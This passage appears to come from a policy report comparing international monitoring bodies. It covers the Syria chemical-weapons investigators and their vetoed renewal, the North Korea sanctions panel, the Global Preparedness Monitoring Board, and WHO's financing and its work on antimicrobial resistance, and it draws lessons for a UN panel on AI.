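The first conclusions came in August 2016, about five weeks before the mandate was due to end. The investigators blamed Syrian forces for two chlorine attacks, and The Jordan Times noted that no authoritative inquiry had done so before. The UN then extended the mandate to 31 October so they could finish the three remaining cases.

They delivered that report on 21 October and attributed a third attack, at Qmenas, to Syrian forces. In August they had been close to a conclusion but could not tell whether the device had contained chlorine or explosives. Further evidence settled the question, including satellite images of damaged vegetation and the accounts of two witnesses who had been near the impact. They left the other two cases open for specific reasons. At Binnish, for instance, they confirmed that there was a canister with traces of chlorine but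 could not link it to any of the places hit. Investigators who put their own renewal first could have left Qmenas open too.

Security Council Report's *Syria* (2016) mentions that the UN gave the report to Council members before releasing it to the public. But journalists saw the text the same day, so holding the finding back would have achieved little.

Russia voted for renewal even though the mechanism had made three findings against Syria. On 17 November 2016, after another short extension, the Council gave the mechanism a second year.

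### The cost of a late renewal

The vote succeeded, but the delay did considerable damage. The investigators had closed their offices in The Hague and Damascus on 23 September because the first extension covered only the completion of their report. In the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fifth report*, published in February 2017, they wrote that they expected to be ready to investigate again by March.

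Uruguay's ambassador later told the Council that the mechanism had been unable to operate for six months and that many experienced staff had left. The ambassador added that staff needed to know whether they would still have jobs in a month. Russia's ambassador replied that sympathy for them should not be an issue for the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

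The lost months may have mattered less than they appear to. By February 2017 the fact-finding mission had not confirmed a new attack for the mechanism's team to investigate, though the team could have spent the winter looking for the commanders behind the earlier attacks. The mechanism also kept more of its methods than its staff. All three leaders changed between the reports of October 2016 and October 2017, but the new leaders applied the standards of evidence their predecessors had set out in the first report.

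### Three vetoes in less than four weeks

The sarin attack took place in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, soon after the mechanism reopened. The investigators were due to publish their conclusions on 26 October, and their mandate was to end in mid-November.

The United States and its allies called a renewal vote for 24 October, two days before the investigators' report was to be published. Russia wanted to wait until 7 November and compared renewing the mandate first to putting the cart before the horse. Britain answered that it was political to make renewal depend on the report. Both positions are reasonable in principle. Voting first prevents the investigators' future from depending on what they find, while voting afterwards lets governments judge the quality of the work. Russia lost a procedural vote on waiting and then vetoed the renewal.

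Edmond Mulet, who led the mechanism, explained the findings to the UN Security Council on 7 November, according to the record of its *8090th meeting* (2017). Authenticated videos showed explosions between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m., when Syrian aircraft were nearby. Outside experts concluded that an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater from which the sarin spread. Laboratories compared the sarin with samples that the OPCW had taken from Syria's stockpile in 2014, and found the same marker chemicals in one of its ingredients. Mulet acknowledged that the team could not establish the type of aircraft or be certain that it had taken off from the Shayrat airbase.

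Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, had taken no samples at the airbase, and had relied on terms such as "probably" and "most likely". Mulet had explained that the town was too dangerous to visit, and that traces of a single bomb would be nearly impossible to find on a base of ten square kilometres. Some supporters of renewal also had doubts. Kazakhstan wanted the investigation to continue because it was not fully convinced by the conclusion about the Syrian air force.

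The Council voted again on 16 November. The draft resolution took note of the Khan Shaykhun report "and its conclusions", so voting for renewal also meant acknowledging the findings (UN Security Council, 2017). Russia vetoed it, and Bolivia also voted against (UN News, *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*). The next day, Russia vetoed a one-month extension that would have left time for more talks (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare*, 2017).

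Russia cast the first veto before the report was published, so it cannot have been responding to the published findings, although it could probably guess what they would be. The last veto is harder to explain as concern about methods, since an extra month would have given governments time to agree on better ones. But Russia did not reject every inquiry. Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons* records that in April 2018 Russia proposed a new UN investigation of its own design, which failed to get the nine votes it needed.

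### What the permanent organisation took over

In 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to give the organisation the task of identifying attackers, and no country could veto the decision. The new Investigation and Identification Team was more secure than the mechanism but had a narrower mandate. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*, the team is not allowed to revisit allegations that the mechanism had already assessed. This appears to exclude the five attacks on which the mechanism reached no conclusion, even if better evidence turns up.

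Other cases were still waiting when the mechanism closed. In October 2017, Sweden had told the Council that there were still 60 alleged uses of chemical weapons in Syria. On 2 November, two weeks before the closure, the fact-finding mission reported that sarin had very probably been used in one of them, an attack at Ltamenah on 30 March 2017. The OPCW team took up the case and had published its report by 2020, about three years after the attack, whereas the mechanism had needed less than seven months for Khan Shaykhun.

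The new team met the same hostility. A document circulated by the United Nations (2020) called the team's report on Ltamenah "biased, politically partisan, factually inaccurate". But the team belonged to a permanent organisation, and there was no yearly vote in which a single critic could end the team's work.

The mechanism's records fared better than its cases. The investigators began preparing their files for the UN archives before the 2016 renewal, when closure already looked possible. The files included investigation plans, analyses and meeting minutes, which published reports usually leave out. Only the records manager could delete anything. But most of the material was confidential, so later investigators could not read it freely.

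Some of the work did reach prosecutors through another UN body, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which collects evidence of crimes in Syria. In *Statement by Mr. Robert Petit*, its head said it builds on the work of both the joint mechanism and the OPCW team. It has supported 251 investigations in 16 national jurisdictions, but that figure covers all its evidence, not only the material on chemical weapons.

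An investigation's staff are harder to keep than its records. The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) had 23 staff in mid-2017, according to a *JIM Fact Sheet* (2017), and they had no successor body to join when it closed that November. To avoid this kind of loss, *Anchoring Accountability for Mass Atrocities* (2022), a policy brief from ELAC at Oxford, recommended a standing body to support UN investigations. Governments could still set up a separate inquiry for each conflict without having to assemble its staff and systems from scratch.

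Because the OPCW is permanent, it could also receive evidence that nobody had foreseen. After President Bashar al-Assad's fall, Syria's new authorities gave it 34 boxes of documents about the old weapons programme, which an organisation that had closed in 2017 could not have received. Kurdistan24's *What 34 Boxes Reveal About Syria's Hidden Weapons Infrastructure* suggests that experts may be able to use the documents to check Syria's earlier declarations and find hidden sites.

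### Fifteen years of monitoring North Korea

The Security Council created the Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2009 to investigate breaches of UN sanctions and report to the Council's sanctions committee. It renewed the panel's mandate fourteen times, every year through 2023. If each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, the chance of all fourteen passing would have been just under one half.

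On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the fifteenth renewal of the UN expert panel monitoring North Korea, and China abstained. The proposed text would have extended the panel until 30 April 2025 and required a confidential midterm report in August, according to JURIST's *Russia vetoes renewal of UN expert panel monitoring North Korea* (2024). The panel closed at the end of April 2024.

The timing of Russia's veto invites suspicion. *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024) reports that a few weeks before the vote, the panel had disclosed that it was investigating reports of arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang. UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export arms, so Russia was voting on whether to renew a panel whose investigation might implicate it. Russia gave other reasons for its veto, accusing the panel of concentrating on "trivial matters" and, according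 to Al Jazeera's *Russia blocks renewal of UN panel monitoring North Korea sanctions*, of repeating biased information that suited Western governments.

The arms investigation may have been only the last of several causes. Russia had once supported very strict sanctions on North Korea, but CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes the vote as arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine them. If so, even a panel that had not investigated arms transfers might have lost its mandate, perhaps a year or two later.

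### A replacement outside the UN

Experts quickly looked for substitutes for the panel. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) examined how governments could continue the monitoring. *Russia's veto on UN sanctions monitoring will further embolden North Korea* (Howell, 2024) argued that the United States and its allies in the region had to take the lead. In October 2024, more than five months after the panel closed, 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), according to a statement reproduced in *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and several European countries, but not China or Russia.

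The team reports on one subject at a time. It covered cybercrime and IT workers in October 2025. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covered other workers abroad and estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, most of them in China and a growing number in Russia. The upper figure is nearly three times the lower one, which suggests how hard it is to count people in countries that do not belong to the team. The team gets its evidence from member governments and public sources, and it acknowledged that it could not independently verify every media report it used.

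To make up for its lack of UN authority, the team warned 35 countries before publication and included any replies that contained new information. It also added lists of countries that had previously hosted North Korean workers and of actions that governments had taken after its earlier reports. These lists preserve some information that could otherwise be lost as the series moves from one subject to another.

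Governments have used the team's findings. In October 2026, 11 countries and the European Union drew attention to them and welcomed new sanctions by the United States, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). North Korea, however, can dismiss the team as an American project. Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026) describes the country's response to the team's report on workers.

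It is uncertain how much the gap in UN monitoring changed North Korea's behaviour. A human rights group in Seoul and the British research group Data Desk found that banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The network that ships them runs through China and Russia, whose governments had already called for lighter sanctions, so trade might have recovered even if the panel had stayed in place.

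### Silenced or ended

Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reported that five governments, including the United States and South Korea, called Russia's 2024 veto "an attempt to silence independent, objective investigations". The veto did prevent future reports by the panel, but it doesn't show whether the yearly vote had already made the experts more cautious. If it had, their findings should have become weaker, later or less specific as each vote approached.

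| Date | What the investigators disclosed | Time left on the mandate | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Syrian forces responsible for two attacks | about five weeks | extension to 31 October |
| October 2016 | Syrian forces responsible for a third attack | ten days | short extension, then one more year |
| October 2017 | Syrian government responsible for Khan Shaykhun | three weeks | two more vetoes |
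| Early 2024 | Inquiry into arms transfers between North Korea and Russia | about two months | veto |

The table shows the opposite pattern. The Syria investigators made further accusations as each mandate neared its end, and published the most serious one after Russia had vetoed their renewal once. The North Korea panel disclosed its most awkward inquiry shortly before the vote that ended the panel's mandate.

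A serious counterexample came in September 2018, when Nikki Haley, then the US ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of pressing the North Korea panel to change a report that described Russian violations, and criticised the panel for giving in. This suggests that governments could sometimes influence what the experts wrote. But the panel's mandate had more than six months to run, so the episode is weak evidence that an approaching renewal gave governments this influence. A government with a seat on the committee that received the reports could have applied the same pressure to a permanent panel.

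Studying only bodies that governments ended also makes experts look braver than they may be. A body that softens its findings to win renewal will probably be renewed, and so be left out of the study. The North Korea panel won fourteen renewal votes before it lost one, and restraint may have helped it win some of them. Checking this would require comparing its drafts with its published reports, year by year.

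### Who needs the Council to act

A veto can stop the Security Council from making a decision but cannot undo an earlier one. If a body has an end date, the Council must decide to extend it, and any permanent member can veto the extension. A body with no end date continues unless the Council decides to close it, and any permanent member that supports the body can veto that decision.

North Korea provides a good comparison because the panel's mandate needed renewal, while the sanctions themselves have no end date. Russia and China tried during the 2024 negotiations to make the sanctions subject to yearly renewal too, according to Al Jazeera, but failed. Opponents could therefore use the veto to end the panel but not the sanctions, which remain in place along with the committee that manages them. The committee amended an entry on its sanctions list as recently as 13 November 2026, according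 to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

This does not prove that the Council should have made its investigators permanent. Russia voted for the Syria mechanism in 2015, but it might have vetoed an inquiry that it could not later stop. The Council would then have had no investigation instead of one that lasted two years. The General Assembly has no veto, so no single government could end the UN AI Panel with one when the panel comes up for review in 2027.

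The comparison with scientific panels is also limited because a panel that describes a general risk from AI usually gives no single state as much reason to retaliate. The Syria investigators accused a named government of killing people on a particular morning, and the North Korea panel named states that broke the law. Such findings give the accused government and its allies a strong reason to retaliate. But findings about a particular attack are also harder to soften unnoticed. Every government could see whether the investigators had attributed the attack at Qmenas to Syrian forces or left the question open. A scientific panel can call a risk "modest" instead of "serious", or move it from the summary to a later chapter, and outsiders may never know whether it did so because of the evidence or because of its next renewal.

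## The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board: a small board that warned of a pandemic

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) is the best example of a small, donor-funded body warning early. In September 2019, its 15 members warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people and that the world was not ready for it. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The board, funded by four donors, was 16 months old when it gave the warning. It had no permanent mandate or assessed contributions, and it did not need governments to approve its text.

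### Fifteen members, four donors and a host

The idea for the board came out of the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2017, a UN task force on health crises recommended continuous monitoring of how well the world was prepared for the next crisis. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank created the board in response, according to a WHO announcement reproduced by Infection Control Today. At the launch in May 2018, they promised "stringent independent monitoring and regular reporting", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *WHO, World Bank Establish New Initiative To Help World Prepare For Emergencies*.

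Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of WHO, co-chaired the board with Elhadj As Sy, then head of the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. The other members were politicians, heads of agencies and experts. All served in a personal capacity. The secretariat, housed at WHO headquarters in Geneva, drafted the board's first report, *A World at Risk* (2019).

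In that report the board thanked its donors: the German government, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives. It did not say how much they gave or whether they attached conditions. The first three had helped to found a coalition for developing epidemic vaccines in 2017, so they already cared about the subject before they funded the board. Voluntary funding is most dependable when donors want to hear about a danger, so the board's experience is little guide to how it would have fared with a subject its donors preferred to avoid.

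The board had an initial term of five years, until May 2023, and continued for about three years after that. It presented the five-year term as an advantage over earlier commissions, most of which had ended sooner and many of which had dealt with a single agency or sector. Its first term was nearly twice as long as the terms of the experts on the UN AI Panel.

### The 1918 influenza in a modern world

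The board based its worst case on the influenza pandemic of 1918, which infected a third of the world's people and killed as many as 50 million, or 2.8 per cent of the total population. The population has since grown about fourfold, and a traveller can reach any part of the world in less than 36 hours. In *A World at Risk*, the board warned that a similar disease could now kill 50 to 80 million people. It added that such a disease might emerge naturally, escape by accident or be released on purpose.

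The board's range of deaths was less extreme than it looked, because it assumed a death rate between a quarter and two fifths of the rate in 1918. At the 1918 rate, about 200 million people would die in a population four times as large. The board used a World Bank estimate of economic damage of $3 trillion, or up to 4.8 per cent of world output. Even a moderately severe influenza pandemic would cost 2.2 per cent of output.

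The board followed the warning with seven actions, and gave each at least one indicator of progress for September 2020.

| Who had to act | What the board wanted to see by September 2020 |
|---|---|
| Heads of government | a costed plan, already under way, in every country that had assessed its capacities by July 2019 |
| G7, G20, G77 and regional organisations | checks on their own earlier promises |
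| National governments | a named coordinator, at least in the 59 countries with a national plan |
| Donors, governments and WHO | timelines for a universal influenza vaccine and new antivirals; options for sharing samples, genetic data and treatments for other diseases |
| World Bank and International Monetary Fund | preparedness included in their assessments of countries' risks |
| Aid donors and WHO's members | higher contributions for preparedness, and $100 million a year for WHO's emergency fund |
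| The UN | clearer roles, and at least two simulation exercises, one on the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen |

Most of these indicators were specific enough for an outsider to check, unlike the declarations of the AI summits. The board could not penalise anyone who missed the indicators.

### A warning that specialists had given before

Others had warned of a pandemic before the board did. At the launch of the board's report, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the most concerning thing was that "this is not a new message", according to WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019). He said the next influenza pandemic was a matter of when, not whether. The board had reviewed the recommendations earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of them badly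 or not at all.

The board also relied on specialists for the science, commissioning seven background papers from organisations including Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security, the World Bank and WHO. One paper, listed on the page for GPMB's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), examined how ready the world was for a pandemic caused by a "high-impact" respiratory pathogen.

This makes the timing much less impressive. The board gave no date or probability for the pandemic, and could have published nearly the same text in 2016 or 2023. One of its three stated goals was to advocate preparedness, so it was always likely to warn that the world was unprepared. A fair test of small boards would also include those that warned of disasters that never came, which are much harder to find because hardly anyone remembers them.

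Repeating a warning can still be useful. Specialists had written for each other, but the board put a former prime minister's name on their conclusions and turned them into tasks with a deadline. It could also point to the 1918 pandemic for a death toll, a rate of infection and a reason for ministers to believe that such pandemics happen. A similar board on AI would have no precedent of that scale for loss of control, so it would have to argue from laboratory tests and smaller incidents, and its members would find it harder to agree on what they were warning about.

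### Three months' notice

Between September and December 2019, governments had time to name coordinators, plan an exercise or start checking old promises, since those steps mainly needed a decision, but nobody could have built a network of laboratories or developed a vaccine. It is hard to find a government that changed its preparations in those months because of the report. One of the report's deadlines, for WHO's members to agree on higher contributions, was their annual assembly in May 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

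The lack of response fitted a longer pattern that the board had called "a cycle of panic and neglect" in *A World at Risk*. In 2018 only a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. The G7 countries had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build those capacities, but did not monitor whether they kept the promise.

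A year after its warning, the board published *A World in Disorder* (2020). Its summary opens by recalling what the board wrote in 2019 about a lethal respiratory pathogen and the seven actions it had called for. In the foreword, Brundtland and Sy urged leaders and citizens to act immediately, with "the grim recognition that inaction kills". The board plainly thought that governments had the information they needed to prepare but lacked the will.

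One of the seven actions shows how long a response can lag behind a warning. The board had asked WHO and its members to work out, by September 2020, options for sharing samples, genetic data and treatments for diseases other than influenza. COVID-19 was one such disease. Reporting from a UN meeting in September 2026, Fletcher (2026) wrote in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* that governments were still negotiating such a system, six years after the deadline. Even the pandemic did not bring governments to agreement, so an earlier or stronger warning probably would not have done so either.

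Governments may also have defensible reasons for not acting. In International Health Policies' *Equity with Accountability* (2026), four critics of current pandemic policy ask who will judge whether another dollar for genomic surveillance saves more lives than the same dollar spent on tuberculosis, maternal care or sanitation. A poor country may take the warning seriously and still spend its money on a disease that is already killing its people. The board's task was to monitor preparedness, so it had less reason than a health minister to weigh such alternatives.

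### A framework that arrived in 2023

In 2019 the board announced that one of its first priorities would be a framework for tracking progress, but it took four years to publish a report based on one. The pandemic must have caused part of the delay. It also changed the board's idea of what to measure, since a country with good laboratories could still respond badly. GPMB's *Global Preparedness Monitoring Board Announces New Board Membership* (2022) says that COVID-19 showed the importance of leadership, trust and sectors beyond health.

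GPMB's *A Fragile State of Preparedness* (2023) was the first report to use the framework. The board rated 30 indicators by colour. According to Impakter, its co-chair Joy Phumaphi, a former health minister of Botswana, said it had not rated any critical capacity as fully met. The indicators had taken two years to develop, so the work began before the new members arrived. The secretariat presented the draft to them at a meeting in February 2023, and it probably carried the work over from the previous board.

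A second report with the same 30 ratings would have shown which capacities were getting better or worse. Instead, GPMB's *The changing face of pandemic risk* (2024) examined the causes of pandemics. allAfrica (2024) counted 15 drivers of risk in five groups, from the social to the political. In 2025, GPMB's *Global health security hangs in the balance* called for a system to track threats, vulnerabilities and preparedness in real time. In 2026 the board examined the damage done by a decade of health emergencies.

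These changes were more planned than the titles suggest. By 2026 the framework had 90 indicators in three groups covering risk, preparedness and impact. The reports of 2023, 2024 and 2026 correspond roughly to one group each, so the board may have been working through a single scheme in stages. But it ran out of time to return to the group it had covered in 2023, so its reports could not show how preparedness had changed since then.

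The 2026 report did contain one simple comparison of the kind needed to monitor a slow trend. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the press release for the report, put the wait for vaccines in poorer countries at 17 months for COVID-19 and almost two years for mpox. A successor could calculate the same measure after the next emergency without knowing anything about the board's colour ratings.

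### Eight years and a closing report

When the board launched its 2025 report that October, it was still proposing new work, including a permanent-sounding Global Pandemic Risk Observatory that would combine the risk analyses of many institutions, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the 2025 GPMB Report* (2025). IPPS is a secretariat that tracks efforts to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of a new threat. Three months after the launch, its *2025 Implementation report* (2026) described both the board and IPPS itself as due to close in 2026 or 2027.

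In its May 2026 release, the board confirmed that it would conclude its mandate that year but did not give a reason. WHO and the World Bank may have regarded eight years as enough for a body they had set up for five. In the same release, the board asked political leaders for a permanent, independent mechanism to monitor pandemic risk, so its members evidently did not think a limited mandate was the best arrangement for their successors.

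The Independent Panel, a group that had reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, wanted something similar. Its survey *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) counted the board among the stronger monitors, but found monitoring as a whole fragmented, underfunded, too reliant on what governments report about themselves and not independent enough. The Panel's earlier *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025) observed that leaders now rarely talked about pandemic preparedness.

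On 12 October 2026 the board held a session in Berlin to launch its closing report on what it had learned from eight years of monitoring. The World Health Summit's programme for the session, *Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report*, listed a discussion of what future monitoring would need, which suggests that no successor was ready to take over the board's files. A closing report is a sensible way to preserve what a body has learned, and the Syria investigators had no chance to write one without rushing.

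On the same day, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that a civil society alliance welcomed the text but complained that it contained few "concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments". The board had attached such commitments to its seven actions in 2019.

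### Where the frankness came from

The length of the board's term does not explain its bluntness well. When it published *A World at Risk* in 2019, it had 44 months of its first term left, so neither renewal nor disbandment was close. In 2026, with no further renewal to seek, it wrote that the world was "not safer from pandemics", which is no harsher than its 2019 verdict that the world was not prepared. If the prospect of renewal had held the members back in 2019, they would probably have been noticeably blunter at the end.

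Seniority is a more plausible explanation. Brundtland had already led a country and WHO, and had little to gain from pleasing either. But the same text was also endorsed by serving heads of agencies on the board, including Sy, who still had to work with governments and donors. It probably helped that the text blamed leaders in general. Apart from the G7, the board singled out few of those responsible in its main findings, unlike the investigators in Syria.

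The board's independence from WHO is harder to judge. Its members did not work for WHO's management, and they stated that the views in the report were their own. They also criticised WHO, for instance for taking too little account of communities' needs. But WHO had helped create the board, housed its staff and contributed to its background papers. The board also had close links to donors. Jeremy Farrar, who became interim co-chair in 2022, was then director of the Wellcome Trust, one of the board's original funders.

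GPMB's (2023) summary of its February 2023 meeting shows the members balancing these pressures three months before their initial term ended. They wanted strong messages that reflected their independence, but also a strategy "sensitive to current geopolitical challenges", and they agreed that their messages should emphasise WHO's central role. This may have been their honest view of WHO, and the severe ratings they published later that year do not look like an attempt to please governments. Still, they were thinking about how their host and the major powers would receive their work.

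In 2019 the board warned of a danger that WHO's own chief said kept him awake at night, and it recommended more money for WHO. Its donors were already paying for vaccines against epidemics. The board could be frank with little risk because its hosts and donors agreed with its message. A report advising governments to move money or powers away from WHO would have been a much better test of its independence.

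## The World Health Organization: a permanent agency with earmarked money

Unlike short-lived bodies, the World Health Organization (WHO), which housed the preparedness board, has a constitution with no end date, in place since the 1940s. Thousands of staff work between the yearly meetings of the World Health Assembly, where its members gather. But each budget covers only two years, and most of its money is voluntary and earmarked. After its largest donor announced in 2025 that it would leave, WHO lost about a quarter of its workforce, although its mandate stayed the same.

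WHO has also worked for more than 25 years on antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the medicines that used to kill them. Of the dangers in these nine cases, it has developed the most slowly while a single institution watched it.

### From membership fees to donors

When WHO began work in 1948, its members' assessed contributions paid for everything, according to AFP's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* (2025). In the early 1980s the members stopped raising these contributions faster than inflation, and in 1993 they froze them in cash terms. Donations paid for most of the later growth, and by the early 1990s they exceeded assessed contributions. By about 2020, assessed contributions covered 16 per cent of the core budget, Health Policy Watch reported.

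In May 2022 the members agreed on a plan to reverse this by raising assessed contributions in steps to half of the 2022–23 core budget by about 2030. The plan does not bind them, because they vote on each step along with a new budget. They approved a 20 per cent increase for 2024–25 and, as WHO (2025) announced, another 20 per cent for 2026–27. Three increases remain. In a May 2026 speech published by WHO (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked members to approve the next one in 2027, at the same Assembly that will elect his successor.

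### Enough money, but not for salaries

In the spring of 2025, WHO had raised or expected 96 per cent of its base budget of almost $5 billion for 2024–25. The base budget covers regular programmes but not polio eradication or emergency appeals. Yet WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) forecast a $317 million shortfall for existing staff salaries. Half of this shortfall was at headquarters, although headquarters had more money in total than its approved budget required.

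Earmarking explains the apparent contradiction, because WHO could not use a grant for one disease to pay an expert on another. Only 42 per cent of the money for the base budget was flexible, including overhead charged on earmarked grants. Subjects that appealed to donors had a surplus, while others had too little money.

| Priority | Approved budget, 2024–25 | Share funded, including expected donations |
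|---|---|---|
| Universal health coverage, including most work on single diseases | $1,966 million | 108 per cent |
| Protection from health emergencies | $1,214 million | 62 per cent |
| Healthier living conditions and habits | $438 million | 77 per cent |
| Data, leadership and administration | $1,350 million | 86 per cent |

WHO's managers tried to even this out with flexible money, which made up a larger share of funds for the two technical priorities with the least money than for the third. But there was too little of it to close the gaps, and the flexible share later looked even smaller. Think Global Health reported that voluntary contributions made up 83 per cent of WHO's 2025 revenue. Only 8 per cent of donors' money for the programme budget was free of conditions or tied to no more than a broad theme.

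### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump announced on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), but the American government ended several funding agreements immediately after the announcement, which cost WHO $259 million in unspent voluntary contributions. WHO also concluded that it was unlikely to receive the obligatory dues the United States still owed, and cut its forecast of assessed contributions for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million.

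Other members also paid late. UN News (2026) reported that, at the end of 2025, governments owed WHO nearly $360 million in assessed contributions for that year and earlier years. Think Global Health counted 46 members besides the United States that had not paid their 2025 dues by the end of the year.

WHO originally proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but its members approved $4.2 billion. WHO's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the reduction at 21 per cent. The approved budget was about 15 per cent smaller than the one members had approved two years earlier. The second increase in dues did not make up for the loss of the American share. If the remaining members all pay, a 20 per cent rise on $887 million brings in about $1,064 million, less than WHO had expected for 2024–25 before the withdrawal.

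The staff bore much of the cut. In November 2025 WHO expected to have 2,371 fewer people by mid-2026, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025). By early 2026 the agency had abolished 1,241 posts, and another 1,162 people had left or were about to leave through retirement, early retirement or a move elsewhere, according to Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*. Health Policy Watch found that headquarters would lose 28 per cent of its workforce and that managers were cutting the two most junior professional grades by 37 per cent. WHO was losing both people who remembered earlier programmes and many of the junior staff who might have learned from them.

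The gap in WHO's 2026–27 budget then narrowed from about $1.7 billion in May 2025 to $1.06 billion that November. By August 2026 it was down to $300 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *High-Profile Departures Shake Up WHO Leadership, ‘Controversial’ Appointee Returns*. In September Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts (RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026)). A body that had needed a renewal vote in 2025 might not have survived long enough to recover.

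Assessed contributions still have an advantage when a government stays in the organisation. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) described a German draft budget for 2027 that cut global health spending but slightly raised the country's assessed contribution to WHO.

### Whether the money follows disease

The best-known study of WHO's priorities, *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (David Stuckler and colleagues, 2008), compared the agency's budgets from 1994–95 to 2008–09 with the harm that different kinds of disease caused. In 2006–07 WHO assigned 87 per cent of its money to infectious diseases, 12 per cent to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, and less than 1 per cent to injuries and violence.

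WHO divided its money in a similar way in Africa and the Western Pacific, even though infectious diseases caused nearly three quarters of deaths in Africa and non-communicable diseases caused about three quarters in the Western Pacific. The tilt towards infectious diseases was much stronger in donor-controlled funds than in the regular budget, which members decided together and funded through assessed contributions.

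That difference is good evidence that donors influenced what WHO worked on, but the study cannot show how WHO would have spent the same money without conditions. Managers may have used the regular budget to support subjects that donors neglected, as they did with flexible money in 2025. If so, the regular budget would look more balanced than WHO's own preferences. The burden of disease is also a debatable standard. An international agency may reasonably spend more on infections, because they cross borders and no country can contain them alone.

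Resistance is a problem of infectious disease, but it was poorly placed to gain from this tilt. Donors often fund a single disease, such as polio or malaria, whereas resistance affects the treatment of many and also depends on farming, sanitation and the habits of doctors. In its 2024–25 budget, WHO put resistance under a heading that also covered access to medicines, vaccines and diagnostics. In March 2025, funding for that heading came to 189 per cent of the approved budget at headquarters and 44 per cent in Africa. These figures do not separate out the work on resistance, but they suggest that African offices had much less to spend on it than a global total would imply.

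### A strategy that faded

Researchers estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and could cause more than 39 million between 2025 and 2050 (both figures reported in Adebowale-Tambe 2026, *Nigeria*). The projection averages about 1.5 million deaths a year. An earlier study estimated 1.27 million deaths for 2019, but the two estimates came from separate analyses, so the lower figure for 2021 does not show that the problem was shrinking.

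Drug resistance is much easier to measure than loss of control over AI. A laboratory can expose bacteria to a standard dose of a drug and record whether they grow, and another laboratory can repeat the test ten years later. AI researchers have no comparable test of whether people could still stop a system.

WHO published its first global strategy on antimicrobial resistance on 11 September 2001. The terrorist attacks in the United States that day deprived it of almost all publicity, but that cannot explain the ten years of slow progress that followed. WHO recommended measures on prescribing, hospital hygiene, farming and drug development, but governments had to carry them out without new money. The agency also had no worldwide system for measuring resistance in common infections, so it could not show a government that resistance was getting worse in its country. In 2005 the World Health Assembly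 acknowledged that countries had not widely implemented the strategy.

WHO's staff kept working on antimicrobial resistance when few politicians cared about it. In 2005 the agency issued a list of the antimicrobials most important to human medicine, which regulators could use when deciding what farmers may give to animals, and it has revised the list several times since. It devoted World Health Day to resistance in 2011. Since 1989, a partner centre in Boston had maintained WHONET, free software for recording laboratory resistance results. WHO had also run surveys of resistance to tuberculosis drugs since 1994. Tuberculosis had its own programme and donors, so money for a single disease helped sustain this long series of measurements.

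This is the strongest evidence in WHO's history for making an agency permanent. A panel with a three-year term would probably have closed after the strategy failed to attract attention, and its successor would have had to begin with a new survey of the problem. WHO still had staff whose job was to bring resistance back to the Assembly. But the revival after 2011 also owed much to people outside the agency. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, campaigned on the issue, and a British review led by the economist Jim O'Neill warned in 2014 that resistance could kill ten million people a year by 2050. WHO's staff had kept resistance available for discussion, and governments took it up when some of them had their own reasons to.

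### What WHO had to rebuild

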